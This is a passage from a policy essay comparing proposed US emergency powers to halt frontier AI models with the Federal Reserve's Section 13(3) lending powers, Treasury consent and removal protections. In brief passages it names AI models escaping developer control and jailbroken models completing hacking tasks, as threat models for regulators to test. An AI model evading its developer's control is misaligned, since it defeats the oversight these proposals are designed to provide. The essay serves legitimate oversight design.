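The congressional committees would receive a copy of such an order within three days and a notice of how it ended within seven days of its end, so by day 25 in this case. The Secretary would also report to them twice a year. The public might learn less, because the Secretary must publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, with redactions where necessary, but not provisional orders. The public would get the Secretary's reasons if the Secretary lifted the order on day 18, but the bill would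 not require any publication if the Secretary ruled on day 11 and the order lapsed a week later.

There is a reasonable case for keeping judges out at the start. A judge with no technical staff might suspend a sound order within days, and nobody could undo the harm if someone copied the model or used it for an attack in the meantime. This reason no longer applies once the halt is over, but Section 8 still rules out review. A court could by then rule on the order's lawfulness without putting anyone at risk, and the next Secretary would know to expect such rulings.

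### Closing the other routes

The sponsors tried to stop officials from using other laws to bypass Section 8. No federal official, including the President, could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk except under that section. A restriction imposed any other way would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue at once.

Whether this clause would have stopped the June letter depends on the stated ground, because it covers only actions that rest wholly or in "substantial part" on imminent catastrophic risk. A later Secretary could cite the export clauses Lutnick cited and deny that catastrophic risk played any part in the decision. The developer would then have to persuade a court that the official's real reason was the one Section 8 covers. That would be easier if officials had spoken publicly of a cyber weapon, as Sacks did, and much harder if they had said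 nothing.

*Congress moves at tech pace* raises a worry about giving one department sole power to order a halt. If a model escaped its developer's systems, the FBI would investigate, the federal cybersecurity agency would handle the defence, and the Pentagon might get involved. Only the Commerce Department could order the halt, but it has little experience of such emergencies, and the bill doesn't explain how the agencies should coordinate. Unless the agencies agreed on this beforehand, their lawyers would have to settle it during the attack.

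### Anthropic's draft: a judge decides first

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a rival bill that Anthropic, the company targeted by the June order, had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the bill's trigger as a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The thresholds match the FRONTIER Act's, but the list of causes is shorter.

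The larger difference is that the Commerce Department could not halt a model itself. It would have to petition a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend a model either. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that the department would have to make its own detailed case, separate from anything an outside evaluator had found. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and it would have to consider the harm a halt would do to the developer, its users and the public.

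Safety advocates attacked the draft on several grounds:

- **One-sided weighing.** Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objected that the draft tells the court to consider the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from leaving it available.
- **Weak evaluators.** The draft sets no standards for the outside evaluators, who certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits.
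- **State powers.** The draft would stop state legislatures and state courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds. Calvin thinks this would probably make a court order harder to get than it is under existing law.
- **Rigidity.** The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the rules.

Hashim considers the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and AI systems that automate AI research. He attributes its weaknesses to a company's desire to protect itself after a "capricious executive branch" targeted it.

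An Anthropic spokesperson defended the draft's contents as "sensible policies" and said it represented the company's Advanced AI Framework, which Anthropic had promoted to lawmakers since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints.

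The spokesperson's answer is only partly convincing. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic's June framework asked Congress to give the government legal authority to block or delay dangerous deployments. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* quotes the trigger as a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", with no mention of imminence. The October draft would still let the government block a model, but only if the danger is more urgent and a judge agrees first. Anthropic published the framework two days before the government shut down the company's models, and it may have changed its mind about how far to trust the Commerce Department.

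A similar disagreement held up a Senate bill. Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to an agreement when disputes with Anthropic put it on hold, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D)*, which relays Punchbowl's unnamed sources. Anthropic wanted the bill to require public disclosure of risks and objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to issue injunctions.

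### What the European Commission can already do

The European Union has had a power of this general kind since 2 August 2026, when the European Commission, its executive, became able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Commission can evaluate a model and, under Article 93, ask the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. It may first open a structured dialogue in which the developer can offer binding commitments. A developer that refuses a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

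The Commission can act without first asking a court, which the Secretary could also do under the FRONTIER Act, but its procedure suits slower problems. Article 93 sets no deadlines for the Commission to act and no expiry date for a restriction. It also deals with models on the market, so it does not expressly cover training or purely internal use, such as OpenAI's July test.

| Law | Trigger | Who decides | Role of the courts |
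|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, Section 8 (proposed) | Present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | Secretary of Commerce | Review only after a final order, with deference to the Secretary |
| Anthropic's draft (proposed) | Foreseeable and imminent risk on the same scale, from a shorter list of causes | Federal court, on the Commerce Department's petition | Approval beforehand, without deference |
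| EU AI Act, Article 93 (in force) | Where "necessary and appropriate" | European Commission | Review afterwards by the EU's courts |

### Acting first or asking a court first

The two US proposals differ in who bears the risk while it is uncertain whether a model is dangerous. If the Secretary acts first, a company with a harmless model loses business until someone corrects the mistake, whereas requiring a court's approval first exposes the public to a dangerous model until the judge rules.

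A rough calculation shows when an official should halt a model before a court rules. Suppose a wrongful halt lasts 18 days and costs the developer and its customers $20 million a day, for a total of $360 million. Suppose also that a court would take ten days to rule and would always be right, and that a truly dangerous model would do $1 billion of damage in that time. Halting the model first then has the lower expected cost only if the chance that it is dangerous exceeds about 26%. If the damage would be $10 billion, that threshold falls to about 3.5%. An official should therefore act on quite weak evidence when the possible damage is extreme, but it makes more sense to wait for the judge when the harm would be near the bills' minimum.

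Neither US proposal requires its decision-maker to make this comparison. Under Section 8, the Secretary must find a catastrophic risk but need not consider what the halt would cost. Anthropic's draft requires the judge to consider that cost, and Calvin is right that it lists no considerations in favour of a halt. A judge who has found an imminent risk of mass casualties has already considered the danger, but would still have to weigh a lawful and profitable product against an event that hasn't happened, under instructions that mention only the product.

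The speed of the courts matters just as much. Even Judge Lin's first ruling in the Pentagon case took more than three weeks, which is far too long during a cyberattack. Federal judges can issue temporary restraining orders much faster, sometimes within a day and without hearing the other side. A law that required a judge's agreement could rely on such orders in urgent cases. But a judge deciding that quickly would know little more than the Secretary did and would probably defer to the government whatever the statute required.

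Combining the two approaches might work better than either alone. Congress could let the Secretary halt a model immediately for seven days and require a court's approval for anything longer. On the same invented figures, a wrongful halt would then cost $140 million, and acting first would make sense at a 12% chance of danger instead of 26%. The Secretary could still act within hours, but no company would lose a product for 45 days on one official's preliminary view. The court would have to review the case properly and rule within a week, which it could do only if the Secretary had evidence ready.

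## Section 13(3): who may borrow, when and on whose vote

Under both US proposals for AI, the power to halt a model depends on how one person interprets a short phrase about imminent danger. Congress used a similar phrase in 1932 in Section 13(3), which let the Federal Reserve lend to borrowers other than ordinary banks in "unusual and exigent circumstances". The phrase is still in the law, but Congress has rewritten much of the text around it because the phrase alone did little to restrain the Fed.

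### Ten days in July 1932

By the summer of 1932 thousands of American banks had failed, and many of the survivors were wary of lending. On 9 July Charles Hamlin, a member of the Federal Reserve Board, wrote to Senator Carter Glass that many merchants with good collateral could not get credit. Hamlin admitted, according to Wheelock, that he could not prove this, but he wanted the regional Reserve Banks to have the power to lend in such emergencies.

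Long's *Revised Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act* describes a more generous bill from House Speaker John Nance Garner, which would have let a new government lender, the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, make loans "to any person". President Hoover objected that this meant lending "on any conceivable security and for every purpose", and he vetoed the bill on 11 July. Glass proposed a narrower power for the Fed the same day, and his proposal became law on 21 July.

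Glass's clause let the Fed lend to any "individual, partnership or corporation", but only if five Board members voted for it and the borrower could not get enough credit elsewhere. The borrower also had to pledge short-term business debts of a kind the Fed already accepted from banks. In four years the Reserve Banks made just 123 loans, worth $1.5 million in total. Wheelock attributes the low volume to the interest rate, which was higher than the one banks paid, and to laws of 1933 and 1934 that offered borrowers better terms.

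Officials read the words "unusual and exigent" loosely from the start. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's *Revising the Legal Framework for Non-Bank Emergency Lending* (2021) collects the early cases. Hoover thought the circumstances existed because banks were turning borrowers away. In 1966 the Board activated the clause because of "the possibility" that some savings institutions might face unusual withdrawals. In 1969 its reasons included higher market interest rates and "rather poor savings experience in some areas". In 1980 it did so for a single Michigan bank that had to pay for cheques presented to it. The 1966, 1969 and 1980 decisions led to no loans, but they show that the phrase could cover anything from a worrying forecast to one bank's cash shortage.

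The limit on collateral was stricter, and Congress removed it in 1991. Brokers had run short of cash in the 1987 stock market crash, but they mostly held shares and bonds, not the business debts that the clause required. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve*, Senator Christopher Dodd wanted the Fed to be able "to make fully secured loans to securities firms" in a similar crash. After the change, a borrower could pledge any asset that satisfied the Reserve Bank. The Dodd-Frank Act tightened the clause again in 2010.

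### What the Fed did with the clause in 2008

The Fed had not lent to a non-bank under Section 13(3) since 1936. In 2008 it opened six facilities (standing lending programmes with published terms) and used five.

| Facility | What it did | Peak, $ billion | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term Securities Lending Facility | Lent government bonds to the large dealers that trade with the Fed | 235.5 | 18 |
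| Primary Dealer Credit Facility | Lent cash overnight to the same kind of dealers | 146.6 | 18 |
| Asset-Backed Commercial Paper Money Market Mutual Fund Liquidity Facility | Lent to banks so that they could buy short-term debt from money market funds | 152.1 | 11 |
| Commercial Paper Funding Facility | Bought short-term debt directly from companies | 348.2 | 120 |
| Term Asset-Backed Securities Loan Facility | Lent to investors who bought bundles of consumer and business loans | 48.2 | 177 |

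These peaks fell on different dates, so they cannot be added together. Total lending under the clause peaked at $710 billion in November 2008. The Congressional Research Service found that borrowers repaid everything with interest and that the Fed took no losses and earned more than $30 billion. More than half of that profit came from the insurer AIG.

AIG was one of four companies that the Fed supported individually, along with Bear Stearns, Citigroup and Bank of America. The clause allowed the Fed to make loans but not to buy assets. To take troubled assets off the books of Bear Stearns and AIG, the Fed created companies that it controlled and lent them the money to buy the assets, so each transaction was legally a loan. The Congressional Research Service concludes that the clause was less restrictive than it appeared. Lutnick's letter of June 2026 was similarly a licence requirement in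 law but a shutdown in practice.

### Why Congress was angry

The loans were unpopular even though they made a profit. DS News reported that Representative Scott Garrett called the rescues "the worst kinds of government cronyism" and said the Fed had made them "without much prudence or oversight". Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and David Vitter, a Republican, complained that the Fed had provided more than $13 trillion. The Economist's *Railing Against Bailing* (2015) adds that much of this went to three firms, Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley, and that many of the banks that benefited were insolvent at the time.

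The $13 trillion figure and the $710 billion peak measure different things. The peak is the most that borrowers owed under Section 13(3) at any one time. The $13 trillion appears to count every loan separately, so a firm that borrowed $1 billion overnight for 100 nights in a row would add $100 billion. The peak is a better guide to how much money the public had at risk, though the larger figure shows how heavily some firms relied on the Fed.

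Critics and defenders also disagree about whether the loans were cheap. A 2013 Levy Institute study found that many were at or below market rates, while the Congressional Research Service says the Fed charged more than the market. Much depends on which market rate one uses, the question that divided Humphrey and Goodhart. A loan can cost more than it would in an ordinary year and still be a bargain during a panic, so the critics are right that it is valuable to the borrower. But a central bank that charged panic rates would do little to end the panic.

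### The old text and the new

Congress answered with the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, a broad reform of financial regulation that included a new version of Section 13(3).

| | Before 2010 | Since 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| When | "Unusual and exigent circumstances" | Unchanged |
| Who may borrow | Any individual, partnership or corporation | Participants in a programme with "broad-based eligibility" |
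| A programme to rescue one company | Allowed | Barred |
| Insolvent borrowers | No express bar | Barred |
| Collateral | Enough to satisfy the Reserve Bank | Also enough to protect taxpayers from losses, with a stated value for each item |
| Votes | Five Board members | Five Board members, plus approval by the Treasury Secretary |
| Reports to Congress | None in the clause itself, though a 2008 law required one within seven days | Within seven days, then every 30 days |

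The Act took away the Fed's power to rescue single companies but gave regulators the "orderly liquidation authority", a procedure for closing a large failing financial company without setting off a wider panic. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Fed during the crisis, later said he was "delighted" that the Fed no longer had to rescue companies. He wrote in Brookings' *Warren-Vitter and the lender of last resort* (2015) that the Fed had lent to Bear Stearns and AIG only because no such procedure existed.

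### How the 2015 rule defines the terms

Dodd-Frank left the Fed to define most of the new terms. Its first draft, in December 2013, largely repeated the Act. Critics noticed that a ban on helping "a single and specific company" might allow a programme for two. In the final rule, published by the Federal Reserve (2015) two years later, a programme counts as broad-based only if it passes three tests:

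- It must provide cash to an identifiable market or sector of the financial system.
- Its purpose must not be to help one or more specific companies avoid bankruptcy.
- At least five persons or firms must be eligible to take part.

The Fed explained that it could not now put Bear Stearns and AIG into one programme, and that a programme designed to save six failing firms would break the rule too. So the second test, which concerns the programme's purpose, matters more than the numerical one. Suppose only one of six eligible money market funds is in trouble, and the Fed opens a programme for all six. The programme passes the numerical test even if five of the funds never borrow. Whether it is lawful depends on the Fed's purpose, which is much harder for outsiders to check than a number. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation points out that the rule is also unclear about whether the Fed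 needs five eligible participants at the start or only at some point during the programme.

A borrower is insolvent under the rule if it is in bankruptcy or a similar proceeding, or if it has generally not paid its undisputed debts over the previous 90 days. A bank with $85 million in assets and $92 million in debts could pass both tests by paying its bills until the day of the run. The rule therefore also lets the Fed find a borrower insolvent from audited accounts or other documents. But someone then has to judge solvency in a hurry, which Bagehot's rule was meant to avoid.

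To save time, the Fed may accept a signed statement of solvency from the borrower's chief executive. If the statement contains a deliberate and material falsehood, the whole loan falls due at once and the Fed refers the case to law enforcement.

The rules for collateral are more exact. Before lending, the Reserve Bank must give each asset a "lendable value", which is its market or appraised value minus a discount called a haircut. With a 10% haircut, a bond worth $100 million supports a loan of $90 million. The Fed publishes its haircuts, so a borrower can estimate beforehand how much it could borrow, and an auditor can later check whether the Fed applied them.

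The rule also requires a penalty rate, meaning a rate above the market rate in normal times. The Fed declined to set a single rate for every programme, because the right rate depends on the collateral and the length of the loan.

The rule still doesn't define "unusual and exigent". Some commenters on the draft wanted a definition, but the Fed promised only that, within seven days of authorising a programme, it would publish a description of the circumstances, the terms and the market it meant to help. It also refused to make its programmes depend on a vote of Congress. The law allows exceptions to the five-vote requirement in some emergencies when fewer than five Board members are available.

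### Too loose or too tight

Warren and Vitter had proposed a stricter version in May 2015. *Warren, Vitter Introduce Bailout Prevention Act* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2015) describes the conditions. At least five institutions would have to be able to take part "in a significant manner", and regulators would have to certify each borrower's solvency and explain their analysis in writing. Loans would carry a penalty rate five percentage points above the government's cost of borrowing. The Fed could depart from some of these limits, but only for 30 days unless Congress approved.

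Bernanke argued that nobody would borrow on such terms. A published solvency analysis would identify the borrower, and the high rate would show that it could not borrow elsewhere. Firms would also hesitate to rely on a programme that might close in 30 days. He compared the bill to shutting down the fire department to encourage fire safety. Simon Johnson, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, disagreed. He thought that a guaranteed quick vote in Congress would leave the Fed able to respond to crises while making it accountable to elected members.

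Jeb Hensarling, who chaired the House Financial Services Committee, agreed with the critics, saying that Dodd-Frank had "tried but failed to rein in" the Fed. In November 2015 the House passed another bill to restrict emergency lending, the FORM Act. Three days before the vote, Fed chair Janet Yellen warned in a letter (Federal Reserve, 2015) that the bill would "essentially repeal" the Fed's remaining ability to act in a crisis. The bill did not become law.

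The final rule came out at the end of that month. Yellen (2015) wrote to Vitter listing five changes the Fed had made in response to him and other critics, including the minimum of five participants, the wider definition of insolvency and the penalty rate. In *Fed's New Bailout Rule is a Step in the Right Direction* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2015), Warren was pleased that the Fed had adopted many of the bill's ideas but said it could still exploit loopholes for "another back-door bailout". A more radical group wanted to abolish the power. The Heritage Foundation's *End -- Don't Mend -- The Fed's Emergency Lending* argues that new rules leave intact the idea that the Fed should rescue firms at all.

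On the tenth anniversary of the crisis, Bernanke and two former Treasury Secretaries, Timothy Geithner and Henry Paulson, revived the argument in a joint article. They counted the Fed's now-constrained lending among several lost powers that had been "critical in stopping the 2008 panic", as quoted in regreport.info's *Former Fed, Treasury leaders voice confidence in regulators' ability* (2018). Geithner accepted that Congress could restore the powers quickly, but said the political will was hard to find during a crisis. The American Prospect called their complaint misleading, saying Congress had made only "relatively minor changes" to the Fed's authority.

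Events in March 2020 mostly support the magazine's view. When the pandemic disrupted markets, the Fed announced three facilities in two days and had six by the end of the month, all under the new text, so Dodd-Frank had not disabled it. But the collateral rule did get in the way, because one facility bought unsecured company debt. The Treasury solved this by putting up $10 billion to absorb the first losses. The money came from a fund whose statutory purpose was to stabilise exchange rates, so officials were again stretching a law to fit the emergency.

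The trouble in 2020 affected whole markets, so it did not test the ban on rescuing a single company. It also provides little evidence about the strongest warnings, which Bernanke and Yellen made about bills that never became law.

### Who decides at the edge of the mandate

Both sides of this dispute argued about how much the Fed may do. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, asks who should make the decision if a central bank has reached the limit of its powers but could still do more to contain a disaster.

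No law can foresee every crisis, so a central bank will sometimes face one that its instructions don't cover. Because central bankers are unelected and voters cannot remove them, Tucker (2015), in *How Can Central Banks Deliver Credible Commitment and Be "Emergency Institutions"?*, concludes that elected politicians should decide how far the bank goes beyond earlier understandings of its role. He adds that the law should lay down the procedure for that decision before the crisis. In Britain, for instance, the Bank of England needs the finance minister's permission to lend outside its published framework. Tucker thinks this gives the Bank a healthy reason to make the framework as complete as it can.

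Tucker (2018), in *Unelected Power*, distinguishes two situations. If the central bank is at the boundary of its legal powers, politicians might formally extend them for a time. If an action is within its powers but nobody in the legislature or the public had imagined it, the central bank should consult elected politicians first. Tucker thinks the European Central Bank failed to do this. The second situation is easy to overlook because the action is legal.

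Tucker calls the main reply the Hamiltonian objection, after Alexander Hamilton, the American founder who favoured a strong executive. The objection is that the agency that can save the country should act if the legislature is paralysed, or if its members oppose a rescue in public while signalling in private that they want it. Tucker disagrees, because the burden then falls on the elected executive. He admits that this answer fails if even the President's open approval would make things worse. In that case, he writes, "We seem to be stuck", and one can only hope for virtuous central bankers. He advises planning so thoroughly that this situation almost never comes up.

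The argument is persuasive for an independent central bank, but it needs changing for an AI overseer who already works for the President. In June 2026 a member of the elected administration stretched export law, reportedly on the President's orders. Asking the President for permission would have made it clearer who was responsible, but it would not have restrained anyone. A decision at the edge of a Commerce Secretary's mandate would have to go to Congress or a court.

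The FRONTIER Act's list of catastrophic risks doesn't cover a stock market crash, so the Secretary could not use Section 8 against a model that people were using to cause one. The bill wouldn't stop officials from turning to an older law, as Lutnick did. Congress could instead follow Tucker and let the Secretary act against an unlisted danger for a few days, then require a vote. Bernanke objected to a similar deadline in the Warren-Vitter bill because he worried that borrowers would stay away. That objection would not apply here, because a halt would be compulsory.

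### What an AI overseer could borrow

"Unusual and exigent" would be a poor trigger for an emergency halt if "unusual" were the only part that mattered, because a frontier model is by definition among the most capable of its time and an overseer could call almost any release unusual. "Exigent" is more useful because it concerns urgency. The law could require an overseer to state what harm it expects to occur before the ordinary procedure could finish. That would fill a gap in the FRONTIER Act, under which a risk can be "present" even if the harm is years away. A bare reference to a "national security threat" would not meet this requirement. A claim that the government needed time to harden its own systems might meet it, and Congress could later check whether the government did that work.

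The Fed's duty to publish its reasons within seven days would also work well for AI oversight, and a similar duty could cover the provisional orders that the FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary keep private. An overseer could describe the kind of danger without revealing how to bypass a model's safeguards, just as the Fed can describe a market in trouble without naming the borrowers.

Voting is another control that neither US proposal has adopted. The FRONTIER Act lets one Secretary decide, whereas the Fed needs five votes on a Board of seven. Tucker favours committees partly because open disagreement helps public debate and partly because members notice when a colleague starts pursuing private goals. A vote need not take long, since the Fed's Board opened one facility after another in the autumn of 2008. But the members would have to be independent of one another, because five officials whom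 the President can dismiss at will might vote as instructed.

Collateral, which an outsider can check afterwards, is much harder to replace. The draft severity scale for jailbreaks suggests one possible substitute, a measure of how much a model adds to what attackers can already do.

Suppose an overseer keeps a set of 200 hacking tasks secret but publishes how it scores them. It may halt a new model only if, with its safeguards bypassed, the model completes at least 15 percentage points more of the tasks than the best model already on sale. If the best model on sale completes 90 tasks, or 45%, a new model that completes 96 is three points ahead and stays available. One that completes 140 is 25 points ahead, and the overseer may halt it. The overseer seals the prompts and the model's answers, and an auditor repeats the test months later.

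Such a test could have settled much of the argument over Fable 5, because an auditor could have used a sealed record of harder tasks to find out whether Anthropic or the government was right.

If every new model were ten points better than the last, none would ever cross the line in the invented test, however dangerous the models became, so the overseer would also need an absolute limit. The test also measures what a model can do for an attacker. Whether a model would evade its developer's control is harder to test, so an overseer might have to rely more on signed statements for that danger, like the ones the Fed accepts on solvency. A developer's chief executive could certify which safeguards are running and what incidents have occurred, and a deliberate lie would be grounds for an immediate halt and a criminal referral.

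Collateral compensates a lender for a bad loan, but even a good test would not compensate a company for a mistaken halt. When borrowers lacked collateral in 2020, the Treasury put up its own money to cover possible losses. Congress could similarly set aside a fund to pay developers who were wrongly halted.

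## Treasury consent: requiring a second official to agree

If the Treasury had to compensate developers for mistaken halts, its Secretary would want a say before each one. Congress gave the Treasury a similar say over the Fed in July 2010, when the Dodd-Frank Act required the Secretary's approval for every programme under Section 13(3). This is a dual key, meaning that two officials must agree before either can use a power.

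### How approval became law

In 2008 the Fed could make emergency loans without outside approval, but it still wanted the Treasury's backing. When it financed the rescue of Bear Stearns that March, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson wrote a letter supporting the loan and acknowledging that a loss could reduce the profits the Fed pays to the Treasury each year. Taxpayers therefore bore the risk of a loss, although Congress had voted no money for the loan and no elected official had to approve it.

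The Treasury itself proposed the remedy in June 2009, under Paulson's successor Timothy Geithner, in a reform plan that would require its written approval for lending under the clause. Congress adopted the idea the following year. The Secretary must approve each lending programme but not each loan, and the Fed can still lend to ordinary banks without the Treasury's approval.

### What the Treasury's money adds

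A Treasury Secretary can approve a Fed programme without spending anything, but in March 2020 the Treasury also pledged $10 billion against losses on each of the Fed's six new programmes except the one for large bond dealers, according to the Congressional Research Service. Congress then appropriated about $454 billion to cover losses on the Fed's pandemic lending, the St. Louis Fed reports.

Suppose the Treasury commits $10 billion to cover the first losses on a programme that lends $100 billion. If borrowers fail to repay $6 billion, the Treasury covers all of it. If they fail to repay $14 billion, the Treasury loses its $10 billion and the Fed loses the other $4 billion. The public pays the full amount in both cases, because the Fed's losses reduce what it pays to the Treasury.

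The Treasury's money still matters because it lets the Fed lend to riskier borrowers while keeping its own loans secure. It also gives the Treasury a reason to bargain over the terms. For example, the Treasury committed $75 billion to the Main Street programme for small and medium-sized businesses, and the Fed revised the programme's terms twice before it opened.

### How long consent took

The Fed's Board generally voted on the day it announced a programme or the day before. In March and April 2020, the Fed had the Treasury's approval by the time of each announcement, so formal approval took about a day at most. Most of the delay came between the announcement and the first loan. Four of the 2020 programmes revived or closely copied ones from 2008, when the Fed did not need Treasury approval, which allows a rough comparison.

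| Programme | Announced | Began lending or buying | Days | Days for the 2008 version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary Dealer Credit Facility | 17 March 2020 | 20 March | 3 | 1 |
| Money Market Mutual Fund Liquidity Facility | 18 March | 23 March | 5 | 3 |
| Commercial Paper Funding Facility | 17 March | 14 April | 28 | 20 |
| Term Asset-Backed Securities Loan Facility | 23 March | 25 June | 94 | 120 |
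| Secondary Market Corporate Credit Facility | 23 March | 12 May | 50 | None |
| Primary Market Corporate Credit Facility | 23 March | Opened 29 June, never used | 98 | None |
| Paycheck Protection Program Liquidity Facility | 9 April | 16 April | 7 | None |
| Municipal Liquidity Facility | 9 April | 5 June | 57 | None |
| Main Street Lending Program | 9 April | Opened 6 July | 88 | None |
| Bank Term Funding Program | 12 March 2023 | By 15 March | 3 or fewer | None |

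Three of the four revived programmes took a few days longer in 2020, and one was almost four weeks faster. The comparison is imperfect because staff could reuse the old documents in 2020, which should have saved time. But it gives no sign that consent caused long delays.

The type of borrower explains the delays much better. Bond dealers and banks already had accounts with the Fed, so it could lend to them within days. To buy companies' debt, it had to create a new legal entity and hire an outside manager. For the Main Street programme, it had to find banks willing to make the loans, and it received more than 2,000 comments on its draft terms. The Treasury accounts for some of that time, since its money was at risk and it therefore had to agree to revised terms. But the Treasury also put money into the money market programme, which opened in five days.

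The fastest case came in 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank failed on Friday 10 March after depositors learned how much its bonds had fallen in value. On Sunday the Fed's Board created the Bank Term Funding Program, which lent to banks for up to a year and counted their government bonds at face value instead of the lower market price. Janet Yellen, by then Treasury Secretary, approved the program and pledged up to $25 billion to cover losses. They announced it that evening, and by Wednesday the Fed had lent $11.9 billion.

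Over the same weekend, officials guaranteed every deposit at Silicon Valley Bank and at Signature Bank, which failed on the Sunday. The guarantee required even more approvals. Two-thirds of the Fed's Board and two-thirds of the board of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, had to recommend it in writing. The Treasury Secretary then had to agree after consulting the President.

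The Treasury wanted the lending to go ahead in all of these cases, so they show how fast a willing second official can act. An unwilling Secretary can withhold approval, as Steven Mnuchin did in November 2020 when he declined to extend several of the pandemic programmes.

### Britain: a veto and a power to give orders

In Tucker's British example, the finance minister can veto Bank of England lending outside its published framework. This veto covers loans to a single failing bank. The Treasury can also quickly give the Bank an indemnity, a promise to cover any losses. On 28 September 2022, when a collapse in government bond prices threatened pension funds, the Bank announced emergency bond purchases with a full Treasury indemnity and held its first auction the same afternoon.

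The Financial Services Act 2012 lets the Treasury start a rescue as well as block one. The Bank must notify the Treasury when it sees a material risk that a crisis will need public money. The Treasury can then direct the Bank to lend if it considers this necessary to counter a serious threat to financial stability. In that case the Bank acts as the Treasury's agent, keeps the loan apart from its own accounts and receives an indemnity. The Treasury must normally put the direction before Parliament, but it can wait if publication would harm the public interest.

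A veto can stop a central bank that is too ready to lend, and a power of direction can make an overly cautious one act. The US Treasury has only the veto, so the Secretary can't order the Fed's Board to open a programme.

### The price of a political veto

The main argument for consent is democratic, and Tucker makes the same argument about decisions at the edge of a central bank's mandate. Fed governors are unelected and serve 14-year terms, yet an emergency programme can put hundreds of billions of dollars of public money at risk. Consent also protects the central bank, because members of Congress who dislike a rescue have to blame the administration too.

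But a politician may refuse consent for bad reasons or demand favours in return. A central bank that expects a refusal may not propose the programme it thinks best, and outsiders would never learn of it. Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chair, opposed further limits on the clause because the Fed needed "to be able to respond flexibly and nimbly". Shared responsibility can also weaken later review, since a Treasury that approved a programme is in a poor position to criticise it.

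The case for consent looks stronger for lending. The Treasury's approval added little delay in 2020 or 2023, and the Fed could still lend to ordinary banks if the Treasury refused. But the argument about public money doesn't apply directly to AI, because a halt costs the government almost nothing unless Congress creates a compensation fund. The purpose of requiring a second official to agree to an AI halt would instead have to be catching mistakes and abuses by the first.

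### Why the second official must be independent

Suppose an official approves 90% of justified halts and 30% of unjustified ones. If a second official has the same record but judges independently, both will approve 81% of justified halts and 9% of unjustified ones. If the second official always copies the first, the figures stay at 90% and 30%.

| | Justified halts approved | Unjustified halts approved |
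|---|---|---|
| One official | 90% | 30% |
| Two who judge separately | 81% | 9% |
| Two, when one copies the other | 90% | 30% |

Two officials may give the same answer because they read the same briefing or because the same person can dismiss them both. The Fed and the Treasury avoid the second problem, since the President can dismiss the Treasury Secretary at any time but can remove a Fed governor only for cause. In 2026 the Supreme Court decided how widely Congress can use such for-cause protection.

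The Court ruled in two cases on 29 June. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, which arose from the dismissal of a Federal Trade Commission member, it held by six votes to three that the President can dismiss the heads of agencies exercising executive power without cause. This overturned a 1935 precedent, as Cleary Gottlieb's *Humphrey’s Executor Overturned* (2026) explains. In *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld the protection for Fed governors by five votes to four.

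The second case began in August 2025, when President Trump tried to dismiss the Fed governor Lisa Cook over allegations that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking office. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) reports the Court's ruling that the President must give a governor notice and a chance to answer the charges. The cause must also meet a "substantial threshold", which depends partly on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the job. Courts can keep a governor in office while the case continues. The Court did not decide whether Trump had sufficient cause to remove Cook.

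Chief Justice John Roberts based the exception on the history of the First and Second Banks of the United States, which had operated with similar independence. He took this to show that the founders wanted monetary policy free of political interference. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, dissenting, found the two rulings in "serious tension". In a passage quoted by Talking Points Memo, she restates the *Slaughter* rule that an agency exercises executive power whenever it carries out a law "against private parties".

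Ordering a company to switch off its model is a clear example of that. Congress could create an AI commission whose members serve long, staggered terms, like the Fed's Board, but the President could probably still dismiss them at will. DLA Piper (2026) reports that the dissenters in *Slaughter* counted the Nuclear Regulatory Commission among the bodies now exposed to such dismissals. That commission is an obvious model for a technical AI regulator because it licenses and inspects nuclear plants.

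### Who could hold a second key over AI halts

The July version of the FRONTIER Act gives the Secretary of Commerce sole authority to order a halt, and later bills keep that power in the same department. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares a revised FRONTIER Act with two rivals, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act. All three would put a new AI regulator inside the Commerce Department. Under the SAFE draft, the Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most other measures, including much of the system for testing models, would not take effect for 18 months.

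Another cabinet member could serve as the second official. The AI Kill Switch Act would give the power to order a shutdown to the Department of Homeland Security, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Congress could require both Homeland Security and the Commerce Department to sign. Homeland Security includes the federal cybersecurity agency, so its staff might notice technical errors that Commerce had missed. A second signature would not stop a President who wanted a particular company punished, because the President can fire both secretaries. Treasury consent would have been an even weaker check in June 2026, since Amazon's chief executive had taken his concerns to the Treasury Secretary the day before the shutdown.

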